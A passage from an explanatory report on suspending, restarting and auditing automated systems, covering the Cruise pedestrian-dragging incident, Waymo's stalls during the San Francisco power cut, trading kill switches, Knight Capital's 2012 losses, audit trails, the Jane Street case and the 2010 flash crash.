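Exponent found that the first impact was probably unavoidable, but that the dragging was avoidable. The software used tracking data from just before the collision to locate the impact. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the laser sensors supplying that data detected only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Its rule was to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact.

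The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay. But the map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for somewhere to stop. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

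A check on the wheels ended the pull-over, although nobody had designed it to detect a person under the car. The check needed no camera image or map, while the pull-over relied on both and on the correct location of the impact. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions because a stationary car may cause another collision. But if the car may have hit a person, it should stay where it is until someone has looked, even if it blocks a lane.

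Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars the following month, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The company said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* that the defect might make a car try to pull over when it should remain stationary.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark, although moving would usually have been safer.

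Waymo's cars were supposed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sent a remote employee a confirmation request first, and the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

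These confirmations are a form of per-action review, and a car that gets no answer falls back to waiting. That works for one car at one broken traffic light, but a power cut triggers requests from many cars at once.

Other sources support most of this account but make the disruption look worse. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. It also reports that Waymo told a city hearing it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but didn't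 say how many cars had stalled. Local News Matters puts that number at over 1,500, which is hard to reconcile with the Bay Area fleet of "more than 800" that Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

Average demand alone wouldn't have overwhelmed the remote staff. If the 7,000 crossings took place over about five hours, they averaged 23 a minute, and 23 people could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a one-minute check. The requests must have come in much larger bursts, or each one took far longer than a minute. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo testified that the cars coped well early on but requested more checks as the evening went on, which suggests bursts. CBS News reports instead that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Both may have happened, because a poor connection slows every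 check. A fallback that depends on remote staff therefore needs enough people for the worst hour and a connection that keeps working during the same event.

Waymo has since changed the procedure. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a manager put it in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, a person now approves a class of crossings in advance instead of each crossing separately. This removes the queue, but the cars have to handle dark intersections well enough without a person checking each decision.

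The change also applies only to traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### Cancelling a trading system's orders

A trading firm's kill switch stops its algorithms from sending new orders and cancels orders still waiting at the exchange. RTS 6 requires firms in the EU to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately.

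The firm can't send cancellations if its computers or its connection have failed, so many exchanges offer cancellation on disconnection. The firm's system sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and if the messages stop for longer than a set limit or the connection drops, the exchange cancels the firm's orders. A five-second limit gives other traders five seconds to take the market maker's stale offers, but with a much shorter limit, a brief network fault can remove all its orders unnecessarily. If the algorithm has gone wrong but the connection still works, the heartbeats continue and the exchange doesn't cancel the orders.

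Neither method closes the positions the firm already has. The market maker with $45 million of shares and $8 million of open buy orders still holds the $45 million after pressing the kill switch, plus any shares it buys before the cancellations arrive. If prices then fall by 2%, it loses $900,000 while its algorithm is switched off. The firm may also be less protected, because the switch cancels orders that would have reduced its risk, such as an order to sell futures to offset the shares.

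A complete fallback therefore has a second stage, in which the firm sells the position gradually. This is still trading, so the firm needs a trader or a separate, simpler program to do it. The kill switch must also let through orders that reduce the position. Selling too fast pushes the price down, but the firm stays exposed to the market until the sale is finished. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, but that doesn't close a firm's positions either.

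### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning because nothing stopped its order router automatically.

The router took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones for different exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

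In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

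The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders in about 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

The first warnings were 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which an internal system sent staff between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

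The engineers then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The two final positions add up to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. Even if the account's figures had lagged by ten seconds, the position would have reached only about $27 million. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its positions, which on $27 million would have been a loss of about $1.9 million.

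This estimate assumes that the positions grew evenly and that the stop would have shut down the router, not just the account. The account also collected trades from other sources, so a limit this low might sometimes have stopped the router needlessly. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been more precise, and the SEC names this as one of the missing controls. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group, which triggered when losses passed a limit, but it had not fitted one to the router.

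### Automatic and human-triggered suspension

The cases differ greatly in how long the suspension took:

| Suspension | Trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car | automatic check on wheel rotation | 4 seconds after it set off to pull over |
| Knight's router | staff | about 45 minutes after the faulty trading began |
| Waymo's San Francisco service | company managers | 14 minutes after the mayor reported a blocked fire engine |
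| Cruise's driverless fleet | executives, after a regulator had acted | 24 days after the accident |

Counting only the 14 minutes between the mayor's text and the pause is too favourable to Waymo, because the power cut had begun hours earlier. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling reporters that it was serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the fire engine at 5:46, and the company paused the service at 6. At 8:24 the chief executive wrote that staff had cleared all the locations the mayor had reported, and had done so before 7.

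People are slow to stop a system partly because they want to understand the fault first. Knight's engineers looked for the cause when they should have disconnected the router first. Stopping also causes immediate, visible losses, while the harm from continuing is uncertain, so an employee who stops a healthy system may expect more blame than one who waits another minute. An automatic stop avoids this hesitation because the firm has made the decision in advance.

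An automatic stop responds only to conditions that someone has anticipated, and the action it takes can be wrong. Cruise's car, for example, started its pull-over automatically, although a person at the scene would have seen the problem at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, regarded Waymo's stranded cars as an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, Fortune (2025) reported. Deciding whether the whole fleet should stay on the road during a power cut requires information that no single car has about fire engines, traffic and the likely length of the cut.

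Automatic suspension suits faults that cause harm within seconds and have a reliable fallback, such as a runaway order router or an arm approaching a worker. People are better placed to suspend a whole fleet or service, where the harm grows over minutes or hours and the fallback needs planning. Waymo, for example, told its cars to park and brought them back in waves, because sending them all home at once would have added to the traffic. People should also be able to stop a system before it reaches its automatic limits, but they should not be able to delay an automatic stop while they investigate.

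### Who may restart the system, and on what evidence

Anyone near a robot can usually press the emergency stop, but restarting is deliberately harder. Releasing the button must not restart the arm, so a person has to give a separate start command, normally from outside the cell with a clear view of it. After a routine stop, such as when a worker crosses the scanner's field, the arm may resume by itself, but only if nobody can stand in the cell undetected.

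Under RTS 6, a trading system that the repeated-execution throttle has switched off must stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. That person should first check the firm's positions against the exchange's drop copy.

The harder decision is whether the cause of the suspension has gone. Waymo resumed its service a day after the power cut, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Two days after that, the company said it was still rolling out its software changes. It had restarted because the power was coming back, which was reasonable if another large power cut was unlikely that week, but the cars' weakness in power cuts remained for a time. Koopman wants regulators to go further and demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

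Cruise said it would install the corrected software on its driverless cars before they returned to the road, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. But it could no longer decide alone whether they would return, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its permit. Cruise eventually shut down.

A fix for one fault can also leave similar ones untouched. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight restricted the hours of the desk's system, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the router failed ten months later. The SEC then required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software process, order routers, automatic capital limits and incident plans.

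With a learned policy, it may be impossible to isolate the cause of an incident. Developers can retrain the policy and replay the incident, but success shows only that the new version handles that one scene. The new version also needs its own tests and proofs, so a cautious restart repeats the staged release, starting, for example, at 0.25 m/s for the arm or a tenth of the usual position limit for the trading system.

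### Commercial pressure on the decision

A suspended system earns nothing, and this affects how much evidence its owner asks for. Let $g$ be the profit from one day of operation, $L$ the loss if the fault returns, and $p$ the probability that it returns that day. If the firm considers only its own money, it gains from restarting when

$$p < \frac{g}{L}$$

A market maker that earns $200,000 a day and would lose $10 million if the fault recurred would restart at any probability of recurrence below 2%. If the fault would also cost other investors $10 million, counting their losses would lower the threshold to 1%. Knight's trading caused losses of this kind. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors traded at considerably worse prices than they otherwise would have.

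Pressure can also distort the estimate of $p$, especially when data are scarce. The day after the Cruise accident, the company's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. According to the report that Cruise filed, the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. The chief executive reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case".

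Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, a fleet that drove another million miles before the fix would have had about a 1 to 10% chance of a repeat. But the executives didn't have this estimate when they decided, and they couldn't have derived it from the safety record, because Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. To show with 95% confidence that such a collision happens at most once in 10 million miles, the cars would have had to drive about 30 million miles without one.

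A company can reduce this pressure by writing its restart conditions before anything goes wrong and giving the decision to restart to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the day's output. In a small trading firm, where the head of risk may also own part of the business, that person may have to come from outside the firm.

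## Auditing the record after the session

A sound decision about whether to restart a suspended system requires a record of what it did. Many faults never trigger a suspension, so auditors also need records of ordinary sessions. Because auditors work after the deadlines have passed, they have time to investigate questions that no fixed check can answer, such as whether forty orders together created a false impression of demand.

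### What to record

To reconstruct one action, an auditor needs six kinds of information:

| | Robot arm | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | camera images, scanner distances, joint angles, the instruction | price messages in the order they arrived |
| Versions | policy weights, filter code, speed limits | algorithm, price collar, position limit |
| Proposed action | the motions the policy asked for | the order before the risk check |
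| Filtered action | the motions sent to the motors | the order as sent, or the reason for blocking it |
| Monitor state | estimated distance to the worker, active alarms | position, loss, active alerts |
| Time | when each of these occurred | when each of these occurred |

If the log contains only the final commands, a robot arm whose filter blocks everything looks the same as one with nothing to do. Auditors also need the raw inputs, because a filter that overestimates the distance to a worker's hand by 15 centimetres will log no violation.

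Images take up most of the space. One small colour camera (640 by 480 pixels, 30 images a second) produces about 800 gigabytes of uncompressed data in an eight-hour shift. The angle, speed and current of six joints, stored 1,000 times a second, take up about 2 gigabytes over the same shift. A factory can save space by keeping full images only around alarms, but it then loses the evidence of faults that no alarm caught.

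The operator also has to be unable to rewrite the log unnoticed. One method adds a hash, a short fingerprint, to each entry $r_i$ and calculates it from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$H_i = \text{hash}(r_i, H_{i-1})$$

Changing one entry then changes every later fingerprint. If the firm sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening, it can't later alter that day's log without detection. This doesn't help if the system logged something false.

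### Clocks and the order of events

To find out what caused an action, an auditor first has to know what came before it. Suppose a robot's camera clock runs 100 milliseconds ahead of the clock in its drives. A hand appears, and the arm starts braking 80 milliseconds later. In the log, the arm brakes 20 milliseconds before the hand appears, so the auditor looks for another cause.

In trading, events are much closer together and often come from different companies' computers. The clock provisions of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) have applied since 2 March 2026. A high-frequency trader's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time by at most 100 microseconds, and its timestamps must be at least as fine as 0.1 microseconds, according to the annex in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). The previous rule, reproduced by the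 legal database Better Regulation, set the same 100-microsecond limit but required timestamps only to the nearest microsecond.

Two firms can both comply while one clock is 100 microseconds fast and the other 100 microseconds slow. Their timestamps therefore prove which firm acted first only if they are more than 200 microseconds apart. Aquilina and colleagues found that the most common trading race lasts 5 to 10 microseconds, so the firms' own records can't settle who was first in such a race. The extra decimal place helps to order events stamped by one clock, but it doesn't correct the difference between two firms' clocks.

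For a race at a single exchange, the auditor can use the exchange's record of arrivals, which comes from one system. That record does not show which firm sent its order first. For a firm's own decisions, the auditor needs to know where in the system the timestamp is applied, because an order can wait in a queue before or after that point. The European Commission therefore requires firms to identify the exact point, show that it stays the same, and review the whole arrangement every year.

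American rules are much looser for brokers, whose clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds for electronic orders, at least 5,000 times the length of a typical race.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records each stage of every order in American shares and listed options. If one broker passes a customer's order to another, who splits it among three exchanges, each broker and exchange reports its part. The CAT's operator then links the reports so that a regulator can follow the order from beginning to end.

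In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, and they reported it complete in July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls it the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. The trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the 14.6 trillion a year in the original plan. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

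Regulators have been cutting it back since. According to Brady's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), the operator no longer has to produce provisional links the day after a trade unless a regulator asks. The final links are due by the fifth day. A March 2026 amendment allows all data older than three years to be deleted, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). The SEC has also ended the reporting of personal details such as names and addresses, so investigators have to get those elsewhere. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

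Who should pay is also in dispute. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* recounts that a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the system and use money from Congress to pay its own costs of running it, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Brokers would report much the same information as now. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the public has 60 days to comment after official publication and that current reporting continues in the meantime.

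The CAT doesn't cover futures, so an investigator auditing a trading algorithm has to get that data from another source. It records the orders the algorithm sent but not the inputs or model version behind them, which only the firm has.

### Recorders in vehicles and robots

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking in a crash. The long-standing American format covers the five seconds before impact at two samples a second. A December 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second in future cars. Even the longer recording would have missed much of the Cruise accident, because the car dragged the pedestrian after the impact.

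UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a second recorder called the data storage system for automated driving. It logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision. It must hold at least 2,500 entries. The timestamps need only be accurate to one second, in which a car on a motorway covers about 30 metres, but entries with the same timestamp must still show their order. This is enough to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the system drove as it did.

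Regulators often depend on what the company tells them. Since June 2025, an amendment to NHTSA's standing order on crash reports has given companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes involving automated driving, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company had video of it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

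The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and their providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They will probably not apply to the market maker or the robot arm.

The Machinery Regulation is more relevant to the arm. From 20 January 2027, machines must keep a log of interventions and of new safety-software versions for five years after each upload. If a safety function uses self-evolving software, the machine must also record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. For high-frequency traders, RTS 6 already requires a record of every order, kept for five years.

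### Replaying a session

The audit usually starts with a replay, in which the auditor feeds the recorded inputs to the recorded versions of the software and compares the results with the log. A fixed check should give the same answer both times. If the log shows that a price collar passed an order but the replay blocks it, the log is wrong about the inputs or the version that was running. A record of the version on each server could have helped Knight's engineers, who removed the new code from the seven servers that were working.

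A learned policy may give a different answer each time, for several reasons:

- Many vision-language-action models start from random numbers and turn them into a motion. Unless the system saved those numbers, the replay starts from different ones.
- Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order on different hardware or with a different workload.
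- The policy used the newest image available when it began computing. A few milliseconds' difference in the replay can give it the next image instead.
- Compression changes the stored images slightly.

These differences are usually tiny, but when a policy is nearly balanced between passing left and right of a post, they can change which side it takes. The next image would then show a different scene from the recorded one, so the replay can't continue from the log and the auditor needs a simulator from that point on.

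Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, but this often slows the computation, and a hard real-time system has little time to spare. It's simpler to log the policy's output at the time and use replay to estimate how likely the dangerous motion was. The auditor can run the policy 1,000 times on the inputs from just before an incident and count how often it proposes that motion. If it does so 30 times, the incident will probably recur in similar scenes.

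### Near-breaches and interventions

The auditor then searches the whole log for moments when the system came close to a limit. Suppose the robot arm worked 1,000 shifts without entering the protective separation distance. Its margin beyond that distance fell below 15 centimetres in 400 shifts, below 10 in 40 and below 5 in 4. Each 5-centimetre drop in the margin is ten times rarer than the last, so if the pattern continues, the margin will reach zero in about one shift in 2,500. The factory can act on this estimate before the first breach. But the estimate covers only ordinary variation, and a breach may have another cause, such as a hand that no camera detects.

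How often the filter intervenes is also useful evidence. If the filter corrected the old policy twice an hour and corrects the new one 20 times an hour, the new policy relies on it much more, even if the arm has never broken a limit. A drop to zero interventions needs an explanation too, because someone may have switched the filter off.

### Patterns across orders: SEBI and Jane Street

Some harm appears only when an auditor examines many permitted actions together. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026), SEBI alleged that one entity bought large quantities of bank shares to lift the index while another placed linked bets in derivatives. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21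 October* reports that those bets included large option positions that gain when the index falls.

An invented example shows how such a strategy could make money. A firm buys $300 million of bank shares, which raises the index by 0.5%. It then uses options to bet against $2 billion worth of the index at the raised price. When it sells the shares and the index falls back, the firm loses about $1.5 million on the shares and gains about $10 million on the options. Each purchase can pass every limit on price, size and message rate. An auditor has to compare the share trades with the option positions to see that the firm profits from undoing its own effect on the price.

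From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street gained ₹44,358 crore on index options (a crore is ten million) and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures, according to SEBI figures reported in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). These are total results, and SEBI treated only ₹4,843 crore, about $570 million, as unlawful gains. Gaining on one side and losing on the other doesn't prove manipulation, because hedged trading often produces the same pattern.

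Jane Street denies manipulation, as Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports. It has described the trades as index arbitrage, which means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. In ordinary arbitrage the two sides are about the same size, so an auditor can check the ratio between them. But a firm may have other reasons for an unequal position, and the order record doesn't contain the firm's purpose.

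The firm also points to two reviews from late 2024, by India's National Stock Exchange and by SEBI's own surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. The reviews covered 16 and 17 months of the 27-month period in SEBI's order, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. The months they left out may partly explain why the reviews and the order reached opposite conclusions about overlapping records.

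No court has ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market. SEBI lifted its trading ban later in July 2025, after the firm deposited the money. The firm then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more evidence, including order logs with timestamps and counterparties. SEBI replied that it had shared the material it relied on, and that counterparties were irrelevant because it alleged no collusion with them. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on access to the records on 21 October 2026.

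### Attribution and revising the envelope

After finding a harmful action or pattern, the auditor has to work out which part of the system to change. The auditor can replay the event, correcting one component at a time. Suppose the arm came within 10 centimetres of the worker's hand. If the filter stops the arm in time when given the hand's true position, the cameras were at fault. If it still doesn't, the fault lies in the filter or its limits. Some accidents happen only when two faults occur together, so correcting either one would have prevented them. The auditor should therefore keep testing the other components after finding one correction that works.

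In trading, the order records kept under RTS 6 identify the person or algorithm responsible for each decision. They don't establish whether an algorithm's designer intended the effect of its orders, so investigators also need emails, design documents and test results.

The findings should then change the envelope. If the scanner logs show that workers sometimes approach at 1.9 metres per second instead of the assumed 1.6, the protective separation distance in the earlier example rises from 1.05 to 1.17 metres, and the developer has to retest the arm with the new value. Audits can also justify loosening a limit that triggers needlessly, but the loosened limit needs a later review, which Citigroup's price threshold never got.

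### How many sessions to examine

A person can't read every record, so auditors often take a random sample. If a fault is present in a fraction $p$ of sessions, the probability that $n$ random sessions contain none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in one session in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 sessions misses it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A market maker needs four years to accumulate 1,000 sessions. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3,000. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises the fault every time. An auditor who recognises it only half the time has a 61% chance of missing it in 1,000 sessions.

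Auditors can improve their chances of finding a fault by choosing sessions that look suspicious. Suppose a fault occurs in one session in 1,000, and half of the faulty sessions are among the 5% with the most filter interventions. The fault is then present in one in 100 of those, and a sample of 500 misses it less than 1% of the time. But this search can completely miss a fault that causes no interventions, so some of the sample should stay random. If the auditor picks the other 500 sessions at random, there is still a 61% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one session in 1,000 and causes no interventions.

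### Supervisors' AI tools

Software can search every session, and supervisors increasingly use machine learning for this. FINRA said in 2022 that it was using deep learning to look for market manipulation. A conventional surveillance rule detects a pattern someone has written down, such as large orders cancelled soon after a trade on the other side. A trained network can learn variations of the pattern from past cases and rank new cases by how closely they resemble the past ones.

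Using a network instead of a rule mainly reduces the number of cases people have to read. Suppose a supervisor screens 100,000 trading records a day, ten of which contain manipulation. A rule that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms. A network that finds the same nine but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 100. Staff can investigate 109 cases much more thoroughly than 1,009, though over 90% of the 109 are still false alarms.

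These tools are limited by their data. A network trained on past cases may miss a new kind of manipulation, and one given data only on shares can't detect a scheme whose profit is in futures. A high score also doesn't prove intent, so investigators still have to build a case from the orders themselves and defend it against a firm that disputes their reading, as SEBI is doing now.

### Harm that comes before the audit

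An audit can't prevent the first irreversible harm. Knight lost its $460 million before anyone could have examined the day's records, and finding the cause of an accident the next morning doesn't undo a worker's injury.

Defenders of auditing reply that it deters misconduct and prevents repetition. Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as on detection. Suppose a firm gains $G$ from manipulation, and investigators catch it with probability $p$, in which case it repays $G$ and pays a fine $F$. It expects to lose money only if

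$$p(G+F) > G$$

Repayment alone leaves manipulation profitable on average unless detection is certain. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine on top of repayment has to be more than three times the gain to make manipulation unprofitable. Deterrence also works only on people who have a choice. Knight had a strong incentive to avoid its loss but didn't know about the fault. A learned policy doesn't behave better because someone will read its log, unless its developers use the findings in training.

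The argument from correction is stronger, especially for large fleets. If 1,000 identical robots run continuously and injure someone once per million robot-hours, they will cause about nine injuries a year. Auditing the record after the first injury to find the cause, then fixing every robot, could prevent most of the others. If the fault also causes near-breaches beforehand, an audit of those could prevent even the first injury, provided the operator acts in time.

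## When many systems each stay within their limits

Certification, hard limits, monitoring and auditing each deal with one robot, one algorithm or one company. Harm can also arise when many systems react to one another or to the same event, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

In trading, the price connects all the systems. When a firm sets its envelope, it treats the price as outside its control and assumes a range for it. But the price partly depends on what other firms' algorithms do, and those firms have made the same kind of assumption.

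### Five funds and one falling price

Suppose five funds each own 400,000 shares of the same company, which trades at $100. Under the same stop-loss rule, each fund sells its whole holding once the price is 5% below what it paid. They bought at different times, so they sell at different prices. Each fund's envelope allows a loss of up to 10% on the holding. Each sale lowers the price by $2.50. Bad news then lowers the price to $95.

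| Fund | Price paid | Sells at or below | Price before its sale | Price after its sale | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $95.00 | $95.00 | $92.50 | 6.3% |
| B | $98 | $93.10 | $92.50 | $90.00 | 6.9% |
| C | $96 | $91.20 | $90.00 | $87.50 | 7.6% |
| D | $94 | $89.30 | $87.50 | $85.00 | 8.2% |
| E | $92 | $87.40 | $85.00 | $82.50 | 9.0% |

The news lowered the price by 5%, and the funds' sales increased the drop to 17.5%. No fund lost more than its envelope allowed, and each could have split its sale into orders small enough to pass every pre-trade control.

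If $p_0$ is the price after the news and $I$ is the effect of one sale, the price after $k$ sales is $p_0 - kI$. The next fund sells if this is at or below its threshold $s_{k+1}$:

$$p_0 - kI \le s_{k+1}$$

The thresholds are $1.90 apart, so the chain continues as long as each sale lowers the price by at least $1.90. If each sale lowered it by only $1.50, fund A would take the price to $93.50, fund B would keep its shares, and the fall would end there. A fund can't calculate which will happen because it doesn't know the other funds' thresholds.

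Stricter limits don't help. If every fund sold after a 3% loss instead of 5%, bad news that lowered the price only to $97 would be enough to start the chain of sales, and the price would end at $84.50.

In a real market, a low price attracts buyers, so the chain runs to the end only if the funds sell faster than those buyers arrive.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report with the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs what happened. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report's timeline:

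| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as a hedge |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices stabilise and soon begin to recover |
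| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price |

The company had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This is sensible when high volume means that many investors want to buy. But the high-frequency traders who bought the contracts mostly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program counted all these trades as volume. If the same contracts change hands twice and volume doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600 contracts in the next minute instead of 1,800.

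The trouble then spread to individual shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, as in the example with the five funds. Accenture shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Such prices were possible because market makers who had to keep an offer open at all times met the obligation with stub quotes, placeholder prices they never expected anyone to accept.

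An automatic function paused trading on the exchange when it detected that pending orders would push the price down too far too fast. In a passage of their report reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the regulators concluded that a pause gives traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. This pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to reconsider, so resetting the algorithms probably mattered more.

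### The dispute over the cause

The exchange, CME, rejected the focus on the mutual fund company. In its reply, which Misunderstood Finance also quotes, CME said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling.

But volume is a poor measure when traders pass the same contracts around. FOW also gives net figures for 2:32 to 2:45, when long-term sellers sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought and long-term buyers took only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to take the other 30,000. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded this gap, so without them the buyers could have absorbed the rest if everyone else had behaved the same. However, the program kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising, so its selling alone was not enough to drive the price down.

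Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify the account behind each trade. They conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by buying up or selling into the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could react. Their work supports the regulators' account but doesn't independently confirm it, because the report's description of the trigger drew on an early version of the same analysis.

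In 2015 the US government blamed another trader, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders and creating artificial prices on several days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay over $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention.

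In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every change in the order book, the list of waiting orders, to the millisecond. Sarao's sell orders were far above the current price, and on the days they studied, orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data but can't rule out that some algorithms reacted to his orders.

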